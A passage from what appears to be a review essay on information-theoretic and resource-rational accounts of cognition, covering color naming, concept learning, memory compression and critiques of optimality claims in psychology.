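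Laming (2010), in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, lists assumptions of Shannon's theory that psychological experiments don't meet: the receiver knows the probabilities of the source, messages are infinitely long, and all errors are equally important. Adding a loss function removes the assumption that errors are equally important. Participants can be told the probabilities, as Dean and Neligh's were, or learn them from experience. But the people who remembered leaf widths still overestimated the spread of the widths after half an hour.

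The requirement for long messages is harder to meet, because people must hold some stimuli in mind while new ones arrive. Laming reproduces results from a task in which people had to respond to an earlier stimulus instead of the current one. Students were right 98.8% of the time when that stimulus was one step back, but 69.8% when it was three steps back. People who struggle to keep track of three stimuli are unlikely to encode hundreds together, at least deliberately.

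Laming also stresses that information is always relative to a question. A glance at the balls may provide a lot of information about whether more than half are red and almost none about whether the number is odd. A glance doesn't contain a fixed number of bits, so a cost in bits depends on which states the researcher chooses to distinguish.

Nizami, in *Paradigm versus praxis*, objects to calculating the information transmitted in absolute identification, the task of naming tones or lengths. In Shannon's theory, the messages sent and received are the same kind of thing, but here the input is a sound intensity and the output is a category label. Nizami argues that one would have to convert each label back into the intensity that would have caused it, and that nobody knows how to do this.

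That objection is mathematically wrong. Mutual information requires only the joint probabilities of inputs and outputs, whose units can differ or be absent. But Nizami is right that the labels don't isolate sensation. People compare each stimulus with remembered ones, so variation in memory adds to variation in what they hear or see. The information measured from their answers therefore depends on the whole path from stimulus to label. The sensation must carry at least as much information about the stimulus as the answer does, but the measurement doesn't show at which stage the rest was lost.

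### Time, spikes and glucose

If bits are to stand for effort, they should bear some steady relation to things a brain actually uses up. Suppose a person estimates a quantity by averaging noisy readings, each with an error as widely spread as the quantity itself. For bell-shaped distributions, n readings provide

½ · log₂(1 + n) bits

One bit takes 3 readings, two bits take 15, and three bits take 63. The third bit therefore adds 48 readings, sixteen times as many as the first. If every reading takes the same time, or the same number of spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send), a cost proportional to time would accelerate when plotted against bits. This may partly explain why the data on stakes and on policy complexity fit accelerating costs better.

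Hébert and Woodford derive a version of their cost for quantities that vary continuously. For bell-shaped signals, it grows in proportion to precision, which is the number of readings in this example, while a Shannon cost grows with the logarithm of precision. But averaging repeated readings is an inefficient code. Someone who could first find out which half of the range the quantity lies in, then which quarter, might need about the same effort for each bit. Whether bits measure effort thus depends on how the brain gets them, and a measure independent of mechanism leaves that out.

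Shannon information doesn't directly measure the brain's energy use either. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, report that the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, rises in proportion to how often neurons fire. If neurons work like the noisy readings, energy use will rise in proportion to the number of spikes, not the number of bits.

Thinking also uses little extra energy. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and accounts for 20% of its resting energy use, but according to Jamadar and colleagues, working toward a goal raises the brain's consumption by only about 5%, or roughly 1% of the energy the whole body uses at rest. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives the example of someone watching television after an exhausting day, whose brain is still using nearly as much energy as it did at work. Kondrakiewicz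 and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains are expensive, but cognition is often cheap*, find that mammals solving cognitive tasks typically use little or no extra energy overall.

These totals can hide local changes. Jamadar and colleagues note that when regions involved in a task use more energy, others use relatively less, so a small net increase doesn't mean that each region's work takes no extra energy. Energy needs may also have shaped the brain's evolution, since a larger or more active brain would need more fuel all day. AlphaGalileo's *Thinking Takes Energy* quotes the philosopher Philipp Haueis, who thinks the energy required for thinking helps explain why attention is limited. This is a plausible reason for having a limited capacity, but a much weaker reason for leaving part of that capacity unused on a particular task, because the brain uses most of the energy either way.

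A more likely cost is that neurons and attention used for one task are unavailable for another. That cost depends on what else the person could be doing, so it can change from one hour to the next even if the task requires the same number of bits and the same amount of glucose. Dean and Neligh's participants had little else to do, because they had to stay until the last person finished, yet most of them still didn't count the balls. A shortage of time or energy doesn't convincingly explain this, and researchers don't yet agree on why such effort is unpleasant.

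## Words, concepts and long-term memory as compression

Even if bits are a poor measure of effort, they may be a good measure of how much information a vocabulary or a long-term memory has to hold. English speakers can see a huge number of shades but call a large share of them "blue" or "green". Someone who remembers a dinner ten years later has kept very little of what they saw and heard. Both look like lossy compression, but we need a loss function to judge whether the compression is good. It isn't obvious how much a listener loses by hearing "blue" instead of the exact shade.

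### The information bottleneck

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a way to avoid choosing the loss directly. Their method, the information bottleneck, compresses an input X into a code Z while preserving information about something else, Y. It minimizes

I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y)

The first term is the rate, which this literature calls complexity. I(Z; Y) is the code's accuracy, and β sets how many bits of complexity a bit of accuracy is worth.

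Suppose there are four equally common kinds of cloud, which bring rain 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. A language with a word for each has a complexity of 2 bits and conveys 0.405 bits about rain. A language with one word for the two rainier kinds and another for the two drier kinds has a complexity of 1 bit and conveys 0.390 bits, so it halves the complexity and keeps 96% of the accuracy. A language that pairs the 90% cloud with the 10% cloud, and the 80% cloud with the 20% cloud, also has a complexity of 1 bit but conveys nothing about rain, because the chance of rain is 50% for either word.

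This is a rate-distortion problem with an unusual loss. The loss from using the word z for the cloud x is

D(x, z) = Σ p(y | x) · log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y | z) ]

which measures how far the listener's forecast, based on the word, differs from the forecast that the cloud itself would justify. In the good two-word language, the word for the rainier clouds suggests an 85% chance of rain. The loss is 0.016 bits for the 90% cloud and 0.013 bits for the 80% cloud. The average, 0.014 bits, is exactly the accuracy that the language gives up by having two words instead of four. The best code has the same exponential form as before, with this loss in place of squared error. But the listener's forecast depends on the whole vocabulary, so the loss changes as the words change, and the usual procedure for finding the best channel can now get stuck.

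With the bottleneck, a researcher can't fit a loss function to people's mistakes, because choosing Y also fixes the loss, but the researcher still has to choose Y. The pairing of clouds that was useless for predicting rain would be ideal for sailors if the two clouds in each pair brought the same wind. A researcher who chose Y after seeing the vocabulary could make many odd vocabularies look efficient.

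### How languages divide up color

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, applied the method to color names. They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies named 330 colored chips, and added data from American English. In their model, a speaker has a color in mind but is slightly uncertain about it. The uncertainty forms a bell curve around the chip in CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space where distance reflects how different two colors look to people. The speaker says a word, and the listener tries to reconstruct the speaker's state of mind. Zaslavsky and colleagues took the width of the bell curve from existing research on how easily people distinguish colors, rather than fitting it to the names.

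To measure how far a language is from optimal, they computed its complexity minus β times its accuracy, subtracted the lowest possible value, and divided the difference by β. Dividing by β expresses the shortfall in bits of accuracy. For each language, they used the β at which it came closest to the optimum.

The average shortfall was 0.18 bits. Under an earlier theory, which measures complexity by the number of common color terms, the average shortfall from that theory's own optimum was 0.70 bits. The optimal systems also resembled the real ones, and changing β alone reproduced much of the variation between languages.

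Whether 0.18 bits is small depends on how well other naming systems would do. In *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) made 39 hypothetical versions of each language by shifting all its color categories around the hue circle. Of the real languages, 93% were more efficient than every one of their shifted versions. They also tested a rival idea, that natural categories are convex, meaning that any color between two blues is also blue. Only 13% of the languages were more convex than all their shifted versions. They then generated nearly a million perfectly convex systems, and many were very inefficient.

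Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, avoided such shifts because equal steps around the hue circle are not equal steps in CIELAB. Shifting a language therefore stretches some of its categories and squeezes others. The test partly relies on this distortion, since the theory predicts that languages will fit the uneven shape of color space, but the distortion also makes it easier for real languages to outperform the shifted versions.

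The assumption about how often people need to talk about each color is a bigger problem. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated these needs from the naming data and averaged them over languages. They tested the model on languages left out of the estimate, which guards against tailoring the model to a particular language, but habits that all languages share can still affect the result. If people everywhere name reds more consistently than other colors, the method will tend to assign reds a higher need, which makes naming reds well count as efficient. A shifted language is at a disadvantage because its categories move but the estimated needs don't. In one of Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld's small artificial worlds, changing only the needs reversed the correlation between efficiency and convexity, from 0.78 to −0.95.

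Treating a language as a single code can also hide disagreement between speakers. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average speaker of Hadza, a language of Tanzania, named only 11.7 of 23 colored tiles, and that each tile received about eight different names. Inconsistent naming isn't by itself evidence against the theory, because efficient systems often leave large regions of color space inconsistently named, as Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) note in *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation*. But suppose a community has two speakers, one of whom swaps the words for blue and green. They would misunderstand each other every time. Yet in their averaged language, each word is equally likely to mean either color, so that language has zero complexity and zero accuracy and lies exactly on the optimal curve.

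*The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* examines Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, whose color naming changed over four decades but stayed close to optimal. Random drift would have been unlikely to produce this result, even if it had preserved structured categories.

However, the pressure for efficiency need not be peculiar to human minds. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a color to another. The networks' vocabularies were about as complex and accurate as human ones, as long as the networks had to use discrete symbols instead of continuous signals. Efficient color words may therefore be better evidence about communication with discrete words than about how well people think.

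### Learning a concept from examples

Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, asked whether individuals also compress well when they learn new categories. The particle-filter models of categorization limit how many groupings a learner can keep in mind, but this model limits how many bits the concepts carry about the examples. Its loss is

α · (error in predicting the label) + (1 − α) · (squared distance from the concept's average features)

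If α is 1, only the labels matter, and the problem is an information bottleneck. If α is 0, it is ordinary rate-distortion with squared error.

The model was tested on three classic sets of experiments. In one, people sorted drawings of rockets that differed in tail, wings, nose and porthole, and the best version of the model explained 93% of the variation in their answers. In another, people sorted ellipses that differed in shape and brightness, and the best version explained 82% of the variation, compared with more than 99% for older models.

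Imel and Zaslavsky say that their model still scores better on the ellipses after a penalty for extra parameters, by at least 68 points on a standard score. The penalty is only two points per parameter, so it could explain the gap only if the older models had more than 30 extra parameters. The scores are more likely based on different measures of fit.

The third set had six tasks of varying difficulty. The model ranked most of them correctly but failed on one that people find fairly easy. In this type of task, one category might contain black triangles and white squares, and the other black squares and white triangles. People can learn this as a rule about two features. The model probably failed because the members of each category have so little in common that their average features are uninformative.

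Even the good fit to the rockets only partly supports optimal compression. The fit depends on the assumption that, after training, people no longer have the optimal code and instead sort each rocket by its distance from the stored averages, which Imel and Zaslavsky acknowledge is not optimal. They also chose α and β to fit the answers. The results suggest that people may store compressed concepts, but don't measure how close those concepts are to the best possible.

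### Forgetting the right details

Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, or general knowledge, from episodic memory, which is memory for particular events. In *Optimal forgetting* (2020), Nagy and colleagues treat semantic memory as a tool for compressing episodic memory. Someone who knows what glasses usually look like can store a few details of a particular pair and fill in the rest when they remember it.

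Earlier Bayesian accounts also used general knowledge to fill in a memory, but they took the noise in the stored trace as given, like the fixed blur in the memory for lines. In Nagy and colleagues' account, the noise in each feature depends on how much that feature matters and how much memory is available.

Suppose the shape of the lenses and the length of the bridge both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 units, but an error in the lenses matters 16 times as much. With 2 bits, the best memory uses both for the lenses, which reduces their typical error to 2.5 units. It keeps nothing about the bridge, so the person recalls one of average length. With a third bit, the best memory would divide that bit equally between the two features.

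The account therefore predicts that memories will drift toward what is typical, mostly in details that matter little. What counts as typical depends on what the person thinks they saw. In a 1932 experiment, Leonard Carmichael and his colleagues showed people ambiguous sketches, such as two circles joined by a line. People who heard the label "eyeglasses" later tended to draw something more like glasses, and those who heard "dumbbells" tended to draw something more like dumbbells. This was a sensible way to remember the sketches if the lost details were unimportant, but nobody knows in advance which details they will need. A witness, for example, might later have to describe the bridge of a suspect's glasses to the police.

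*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026) models a brain in which the hippocampus stores compressed episodes and the neocortex learns general knowledge by reconstructing them. That knowledge then shapes how the brain stores new episodes and gradually makes old memories more typical. This saves space, but if the brain discards details that seem unusual too early, it may never learn that they are common.

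### Passing knowledge down a chain

Something similar can happen when people learn from one another. *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* (Imel, Culbertson and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed two experiments in which each person learned made-up words from a sample of the previous person's answers, then named the full set of items for the next person. One experiment used colors, and the other used 64 circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. The vocabularies began at random and moved toward the optimal curve over the generations.

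In all but two chains in each experiment, the final vocabulary was more efficient than 1,000 shuffled versions of itself. Nearly any vocabulary that groups similar things would pass this test, because shuffling scatters each word across unrelated stimuli. Two of the twelve chains with circles ended with vocabularies that made no distinctions, which is optimal at zero bits but useless for communication.

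Most chains kept informative words, which is surprising because the participants never had to communicate and a single word is easiest to learn. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, used neural networks to simulate the pressures of learning and communication. The two together led to efficient, human-like color names more clearly than either did alone.

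Losing detail can make a vocabulary tidier, but a community must preserve most detail to accumulate knowledge. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) simulate learners who estimate how often three kinds of event occur. The true frequencies are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner sees one event, updates their beliefs and passes them to the next generation through a channel with a limited rate.

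After 20 generations, learners whose channel carried more than about 10 bits did almost as well as those with perfect communication. At somewhat lower rates, knowledge grew for a while and then leveled off. Below about 7 bits, learners did worse than someone who started from scratch. Chains that passed on two or three bits did worse than chains that passed on none.

A channel that carries no information can still make the next learner's estimates less accurate, because the learner believes its output. At a rate of zero, the channel usually delivers a belief equivalent to having seen three events of each kind. If the learner then sees an event of the most common kind, they estimate that kind's frequency at 38%. Without the message, they would estimate 50%, which is closer to the truth.

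The channel is optimal only for the source that Prystawski and colleagues assumed, in which weak and strong beliefs are equally common, but the first learners in the chain have only weak beliefs. The learners also take each message at face value, whereas someone who knew how little information a message could carry would ignore it. The simulation therefore shows the danger of using a code built for the wrong source, and the harm at low rates may not apply to people who can judge how reliable their teachers are.

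### Number sense under a rate limit

Artificial systems are useful test cases because researchers can set their capacity directly. In *A rate-distortion perspective on the emergence of number sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to compress and reconstruct 50,000 pictures, each containing 1 to 50 squares. The networks were not given the number of squares. D'Amato and colleagues then tested how well a simple formula could estimate the number from the compressed version.

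The average error was 1.7 squares with a capacity of 5,000 nats and 5.1 squares with 50 nats. At 50 nats, the estimates for large numbers were also too low, as people's often are after only a glimpse. In a separate task, judging which of two pictures had more items, networks with 300 to 1,000 nats covered the range of human performance.

That range equals about 430 to 1,440 bits, while people's judgments of a single quantity usually carry two or three bits. The networks had to store whole pictures, and number was only one of many things they could keep, so the range doesn't measure anyone's capacity for number.

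Identifying a number from 1 to 50 takes at most 3.9 nats, so even the smallest network had more than ten times the capacity it needed to count perfectly. When D'Amato and colleagues also trained a 50-nat network to report the number, its average error was still 3.7. They attribute this error mainly to limited capacity, but it must also reflect the need to reconstruct the picture and the limits of what the network learned. A mind can likewise do badly at one task because it uses its capacity for something else.

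### Are human concepts less efficient than a machine's?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared human concepts with those of more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The category "bird", for example, included robins and bats. A language model represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. Shani and colleagues grouped these points with k-means, a standard procedure that tries to minimize the average squared distance between each point and the center of its cluster.

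The models' clusters matched human categories better than chance, but most models only weakly reflected which items people find typical of a category, such as robins for birds. To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues scored each grouping by adding its complexity to the average squared distance of its items from their cluster's center. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people accept some inefficiency to keep richer meanings.

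The comparison was almost bound to favor the models, because it measures distances for both the human categories and the k-means clusters on the model's own map. K-means searches for the clusters with the smallest squared distances on that map.

Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the bat at 2 and the mouse at 6. K-means with two clusters groups the bat with the birds and puts the mouse in its own cluster. People group the bat with the mouse. On Shani and colleagues' measure, where lower is better, the machine's grouping scores 1.3 and the human one 3.1. But the human grouping provides 1 bit of information about whether an animal nurses its young, compared with 0.3 bits from the machine's. The machine's grouping provides more about whether an animal flies, 0.8 bits compared with 0.3, so which grouping is more efficient depends on what it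 is used for.

Shani and colleagues state that they had no outside variable to serve as Y, so they used closeness within each cluster instead. They also found no link between a model's efficiency score and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They take this as a sign that the apparent inefficiency of human concepts serves flexible thinking. The lack of a link is better evidence that the score measures something of little use, because the finding compares models with each other and involves no human concepts.

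Researchers can score how people and machines name colors using the same color map, which is based on human vision. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash named colors much as English speakers do and was also highly efficient, although nobody had trained it to be. On this measure, people are not less efficient than machines.

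A set of concepts that comes close to a compression optimum is good only if the loss function reflects what people use the concepts for. People use the same categories to predict behavior, give warnings, cook and tell stories, and the best compromise among these uses will usually look wasteful when judged by any one of them. To show that human concepts are inefficient, a researcher would have to specify the uses in advance and then find other concepts that are no more complex and serve those uses better.

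## What a close fit to an optimal model shows

Color vocabularies, memory for arrows and choices between keys all come fairly close to some calculated optimum. From results like these, researchers often infer that minds make good use of their limits. The inference has four steps:

1. Specify a goal, an environment and a limit.
2. Work out the best behavior possible under those conditions.
3. Observe that people behave in nearly the same way.
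4. Conclude that the mind is adapted to those conditions, or even that it performs the calculation itself.

A match supports this conclusion only if there is reason to think that adaptation brings people close to the optimum, and if a mind without that adaptation would probably have fit the model less well. Critics have questioned both conditions.

### Four uses for an optimum

Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes four uses of optimality claims, each of which requires different evidence. Three of them come from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who described them for biology in 2001.

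A close fit to an optimal model doesn't by itself explain why people draw the 24 cm line as 22 cm. People must also answer this way because it is optimal, perhaps because feedback or natural selection favored it, rather than because they sometimes recall a recent line instead. Testing the hypothesis that human thinking is generally close to optimal requires a fair sample of tasks, including ones that people do badly. If optimality is only a heuristic for finding models, a mismatch can't refute it, but for the same reason its success doesn't show that people are optimal.

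Fleig-Goldstein adds a use in which the evidence comes from the mismatches. A teacher has more reason to suspect cheating if two students give the same wrong answer in an exam than if both give the right one. Likewise, all good methods of solving a problem give similar answers, so there is little reason to think a person and a model use the same method just because both do well. An unusual error that they share is better evidence that they use the same method.

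A close match to an optimal model does not by itself show that the mind performs the model's calculation. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, distinguish "methodological" Bayesians, who use the optimal model only as a benchmark, from "theoretical" Bayesians, who believe that the mind stores probabilities and combines them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They complain that researchers often shift from one position to the other, and that they rarely compare an optimal model with theories in which people are simply good at the task, although the two kinds of theory are bound to make similar predictions.

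In the line-length example, different weightings can predict very similar performance. The best estimate gives equal weight to the remembered length and the average length, and its average squared error is 2. Someone who gives the remembered length 60% of the weight is clearly using the wrong weighting, but their average squared error is 2.08, only 4% above the minimum.

### Why expect an optimum at all?

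The usual reason is natural selection. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo work out how much an organism should perceive if both information and mistakes are costly. The environment has N equally common states. Recognizing a state correctly carries no penalty, while each possible confusion has a fixed penalty drawn at random. The organism's total cost is

D + r/β

where D is the average penalty, r is the rate at which the organism takes in information and 1/β is the cost of each unit of information. The higher the total, the lower the organism's fitness.

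As the number of states grows, the information an organism needs depends on the smallest penalty that any confusion can have, which Marzen and DeDeo call the minimal confound. Suppose penalties average 1 but can be arbitrarily small, and the organism tolerates an average penalty of 0.01. If the penalties follow an exponential distribution, about 1% of the other states can be mistaken for any given state at a penalty below 0.01. The organism therefore only has to narrow the possibilities to about one in a hundred, which takes at most 6.6 bits. A larger environment has more states to distinguish but proportionally more acceptable substitutes for each. So 6.6 bits are enough even for a billion states, although identifying each one exactly would take 30.

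If every confusion has a penalty of at least 1 and the organism needs to keep its average penalty to one half or less, it must identify the state correctly at least half the time. That takes at least 2.3 bits with 100 states and at least 5.6 bits with 10,000, and the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

If environments become more complex faster than nervous systems become more efficient, organisms can't stay in this second, high-fidelity regime. Marzen and DeDeo predict that perception will settle near the boundary between the two regimes, where an animal can barely make the least important distinctions. For example, a predator should evolve to tell toxic prey from edible prey, but not to tell apart two equally toxic species.

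The model gives a good reason to expect selection to favor leaving out information. It gives a weaker reason to expect an optimum, because Marzen and DeDeo assume that the organism already has the best code for its rate and do not include the work of processing the information. The regime that requires little information also depends on the kind of environment. They note that this regime does not exist for a bell-curve source with squared error, where a wider range of stimuli always requires more information for the same accuracy.

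Selection may also stop short of the best code. Bowers and Davis point out that biologists often expect evolution to produce solutions that are good enough, or better than the available alternatives, but not optimal. They give the light-sensitive cells at the back of the retina as an example of bad design. Bayesian theories are compatible with any amount of bad design in the senses, because they require only that the brain make near-optimal decisions with whatever the senses provide. But evolution produced both the eye and the parts of the brain that make decisions, so it is odd to expect bad design in one and near-optimal design in the other. Selection is also weak near the optimum, because an animal that weights its memories slightly wrong, like the person with 4% more squared error, will rarely die as a result.

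### Adjusting the model afterward

A researcher who expects behavior to be optimal has many ways to build a model in which it is. Jones and Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), object that Bayesian models of the mind usually assume things about the environment that nobody has measured. They argue that Bayes' rule is simple, and that the substance of a model lies in the hypotheses it allows and the way it approximates the answer. Bowers and Davis add that researchers can change so many parts of these models after seeing the data that they could explain almost any behavior as optimal.

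In one of their examples, objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. Yair Weiss and his colleagues explained this in 2002 by assuming that people expect things to move slowly and rely on this expectation more when they see poorly. The team acknowledged having no direct evidence for this expectation. Later experiments found that at low contrast, fast objects often seem faster than they are. Two modelers, one from the original team, replied that the model could fit such data with a different expectation about high speeds.

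If an optimal model gives equal weight to a blurry view and a prior expectation, the perceived speed is halfway between the actual speed and the expected speed. A speed of 10 that looks like 8 then implies an expected speed of 6, and one that looks like 11 implies an expected speed of 12. The model can fit either result unless someone measures what people expect.

Researchers can adjust the goals they attribute to people just as freely. Goalkeepers facing a penalty kick save more shots if they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. One team of researchers argued that jumping early is optimal because goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal if they haven't jumped. Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but note that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too. More generally, nearly any pattern of errors is optimal for some loss,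 as the theorem on matching a loss function to a channel shows.

*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* (Marcus and Davis, 2013) examines how researchers choose their assumptions about the environment. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) had asked people questions such as how long a poem is if a friend's favorite line is line 5. People's answers looked optimal, given the lengths of real poems and the assumption that any line is equally likely to be a favorite. Marcus and Davis checked a collection of favorite passages and found that most came from the beginning or end of the poem, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. The optimal answer depends on where favorite lines fall. If people only ever quoted first and last lines, for example, the optimal answer for line 5 would be a five-line poem.

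People also estimated the total earnings of a movie that had taken in $10 million so far. In the model, people are equally likely to hear about a movie at any point in its earnings. But movies make most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* had earned $158 million after three days, so hardly anyone could have heard that it had reached $10 million. Judged by a model with a more realistic assumption, people's estimates were too high.

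How well a model fits also depends on its rule for turning probabilities into answers. Suppose a speaker wants to refer to one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. In a 2012 model by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, speakers choose a word in proportion to how specific it is. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. If all three objects are equally likely, a listener who hears "blue" should then be 60% sure that the speaker means the blue square. If speakers instead always choose the most specific word, as standard decision theory recommends, the listener should be certain. The model with the proportional rule fits people's bets very well, and Marcus and Davis show that the alternative fits them badly. People's answers therefore match a model in which the speaker does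 not choose optimally.

Researchers also choose which tasks to study. In one experiment, people judged whether towers of blocks would fall, and their answers fit a model in which people know Newton's laws and err only by slightly misperceiving the blocks' positions. Marcus and Davis applied the model to balance beams, which obey the same laws. It predicted that people would always be right for a wide range of arrangements, but children and many adults without training in physics make mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring how far each is from the pivot. Marcus and Davis suspect that researchers publish good fits, like the one for towers, more often than poor fits, like the one for beams.

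### How common are failures?

Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed suboptimal decisions in perception in 2018. Rahnev later wrote that they had found suboptimality to be the norm even in laboratory tasks, which are among the simplest any organism faces. This is evidence against the empirical hypothesis that minds are generally near-optimal, but it is not direct evidence against resource rationality, because each failure may be due to a limit that researchers left out of their models.

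In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Rahnev argued that such explanations are too easy to find. For example, people often make too little use of stated probabilities. Suppose someone knows that a target will appear on 80% of trials (odds of 4 to 1) but acts as if the figure were 67% (odds of 2 to 1). They might represent 80% as 67% and then decide optimally, or represent 80% correctly and then decide badly, and both accounts predict exactly the same choices.

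Rahnev therefore demands a model with no free parameters from anyone who claims that people are rational. In this example, the researcher would first measure how each person misrepresents probabilities and then use that measurement, unchanged, to predict that person's decisions. Very few studies do this, though Laughlin's work on the blowfly's eye comes close. Sims's prediction about consonants in noise only partly meets the demand, because he inferred the losses from people's mistakes.

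### What defenders reply

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) answered that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed what Bayesian modelers are trying to do and had not tested the approach against any specific alternative. The second complaint is reasonable, since a flexible theory may still be the best one available. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that it is not always clear that Bayesian explanations amount to more than the claim that people perform nearly optimally.

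Lieder and Griffiths conceded more in their reply to commentators, agreeing that people may be far from rational in some situations. They use the assumption of optimality to search through the endless possible mechanisms of the mind, and they hold that a successful model shows only that the assumption is useful. The charge of telling just-so stories does little to undermine this heuristic use of optimality, as long as researchers test the mechanisms they find. But they also wrote in their original article that people's ways of deciding seem "surprisingly resource-rational". That is an empirical claim, as Rahnev pointed out, and it needs the stricter kind of evidence.

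Lieder and Griffiths's main safeguard against flexibility is to require evidence for each assumed limit. They conceded that researchers might leave unsuccessful analyses unpublished, but said they had seen no sign of this. Some of their other replies show why critics worry. For example, people are bad at remembering ten-digit numbers, even though this would often be useful, and Lieder and Griffiths suggested that human memory may be optimal for the environments in which it evolved. That may be true, but it lets researchers choose a different environment after a model fails.

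Lieder and Griffiths also answered Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues, who had described an illusion in which one heavy box feels heavier than the same box together with two light ones. This looks like the opposite of rational inference, since adding boxes can't reduce the weight. Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people estimate volume and density separately, pull each estimate toward what is typical, and multiply the two.

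Suppose the heavy box has a volume of 1 and a density of 6, so it weighs 6 units. All three boxes together have a volume of 3 and an average density of 2.2, so they weigh 6.6. If the typical volume is 2 and the typical density is 3, and people's estimates fall halfway between the actual and typical values, the single box seems to weigh 1.5 × 4.5, or 6.75, and the three together 2.5 × 2.6, or 6.5, so the model produces the illusion. If the typical density is 4 instead, the estimates are 7.5 and 7.75, and the illusion disappears. The explanation therefore depends on the volumes and densities people expect boxes to have, which someone would have to measure.

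### Neptune and Vulcan

Fleig-Goldstein offers a more ambitious defense, based on the historian and philosopher George Smith's analysis of research on gravity. Newton inferred from the motions of the planets that the Sun attracts them with a force that varies very nearly as the inverse square of their distance. He extended this law to all matter and treated it as exact until observations showed otherwise. From then on, if a planet strayed from its calculated orbit, that was a sign that the calculation had left something out. Astronomers resolved an old anomaly in the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn by working out a subtle effect of the two planets on each other. Including that effect in their calculations allowed them to see an anomaly in the orbit of Uranus, which led them to Neptune in 1846.

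Fleig-Goldstein proposes that psychologists treat optimality in the same way. They would start from tasks in which people are nearly optimal, assume that people make the best possible use of their resources everywhere, and trace each deviation to a missing detail. In categorization, for example, people choose each grouping about as often as it is likely to be correct under the ideal model. If that probability is 10%, about 10% of people choose the grouping, although nobody should. Psychologists could not notice this pattern without the ideal model. The pattern suggested that people keep only one randomly chosen grouping in mind. People perform worse when they keep only one, which then suggested that keeping more takes extra mental resources.

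The comparison explains well why an optimal model can be worth building even if people don't match it. But Newton's starting point was much stronger. The known planets all followed his law closely, whereas people are nearly optimal in some tasks and far from it in others, and researchers may have picked the tasks in which people do well. A new planet must also pull on all the other planets, by an amount that its mass and distance determine, but a new mental limit may affect only the task that prompted a researcher to propose it. The single information limit that Bates, Sims and Jacobs proposed would avoid this problem.

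Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from Newton's predictions. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune, proposed that another unseen mass, near the Sun, caused the drift. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades. It did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the drift with a new theory of gravity. Both Neptune and Vulcan accounted for the anomalies that had suggested them, but astronomers confirmed only Neptune by telescope.

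Psychologists therefore need evidence of a limit besides the mismatch that led them to propose it. Sometimes the same data can provide it. Suppose that people who see the 24 cm line draw 23 cm on average, not 22. A defender of optimality could say that their memory is more precise than researchers had assumed, with a typical error of about 1.2 cm instead of 2. If so, their answers should vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 0.9 cm. If their memory is no more precise than researchers had assumed and they simply trust it too much, the standard deviation should be 1.5 cm. The variation in their answers can therefore show whether their memory is more precise.

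By this test, the limits proposed so far have uneven support. Experiments that changed the penalty for taking longer give some support to the explanation of anchoring. Sims and colleagues found nearly equal capacities for remembering arrows and lines, which is encouraging, but they estimated both from errors in very similar tasks. The assumed burden of keeping a second grouping in mind has no independent support yet. Fleig-Goldstein requires a newly added limit to improve predictions beyond the mismatch that led to it, and says this has yet to be done for categorization.

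Identifying cognitive limits may be slow. Dimov (2020), in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, points out that even the simplest behavior depends on most of the mind, which makes it hard to isolate any one limit.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that the limits researchers discover will remain even if the assumption of optimality eventually fails, just as the masses of the planets remained after Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. That is true only of limits that really exist, as Neptune did and Vulcan did not. Fleig-Goldstein lists the failure of universal optimality among the possible reasons for a mismatch, but researchers also need to know when to choose that explanation. If the limits they add to explain one task repeatedly fail to appear in others, they should start to doubt optimality instead of adding another limit.

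A severe test, meaning one that a mind would probably fail if it were not close to optimal, would require researchers to:

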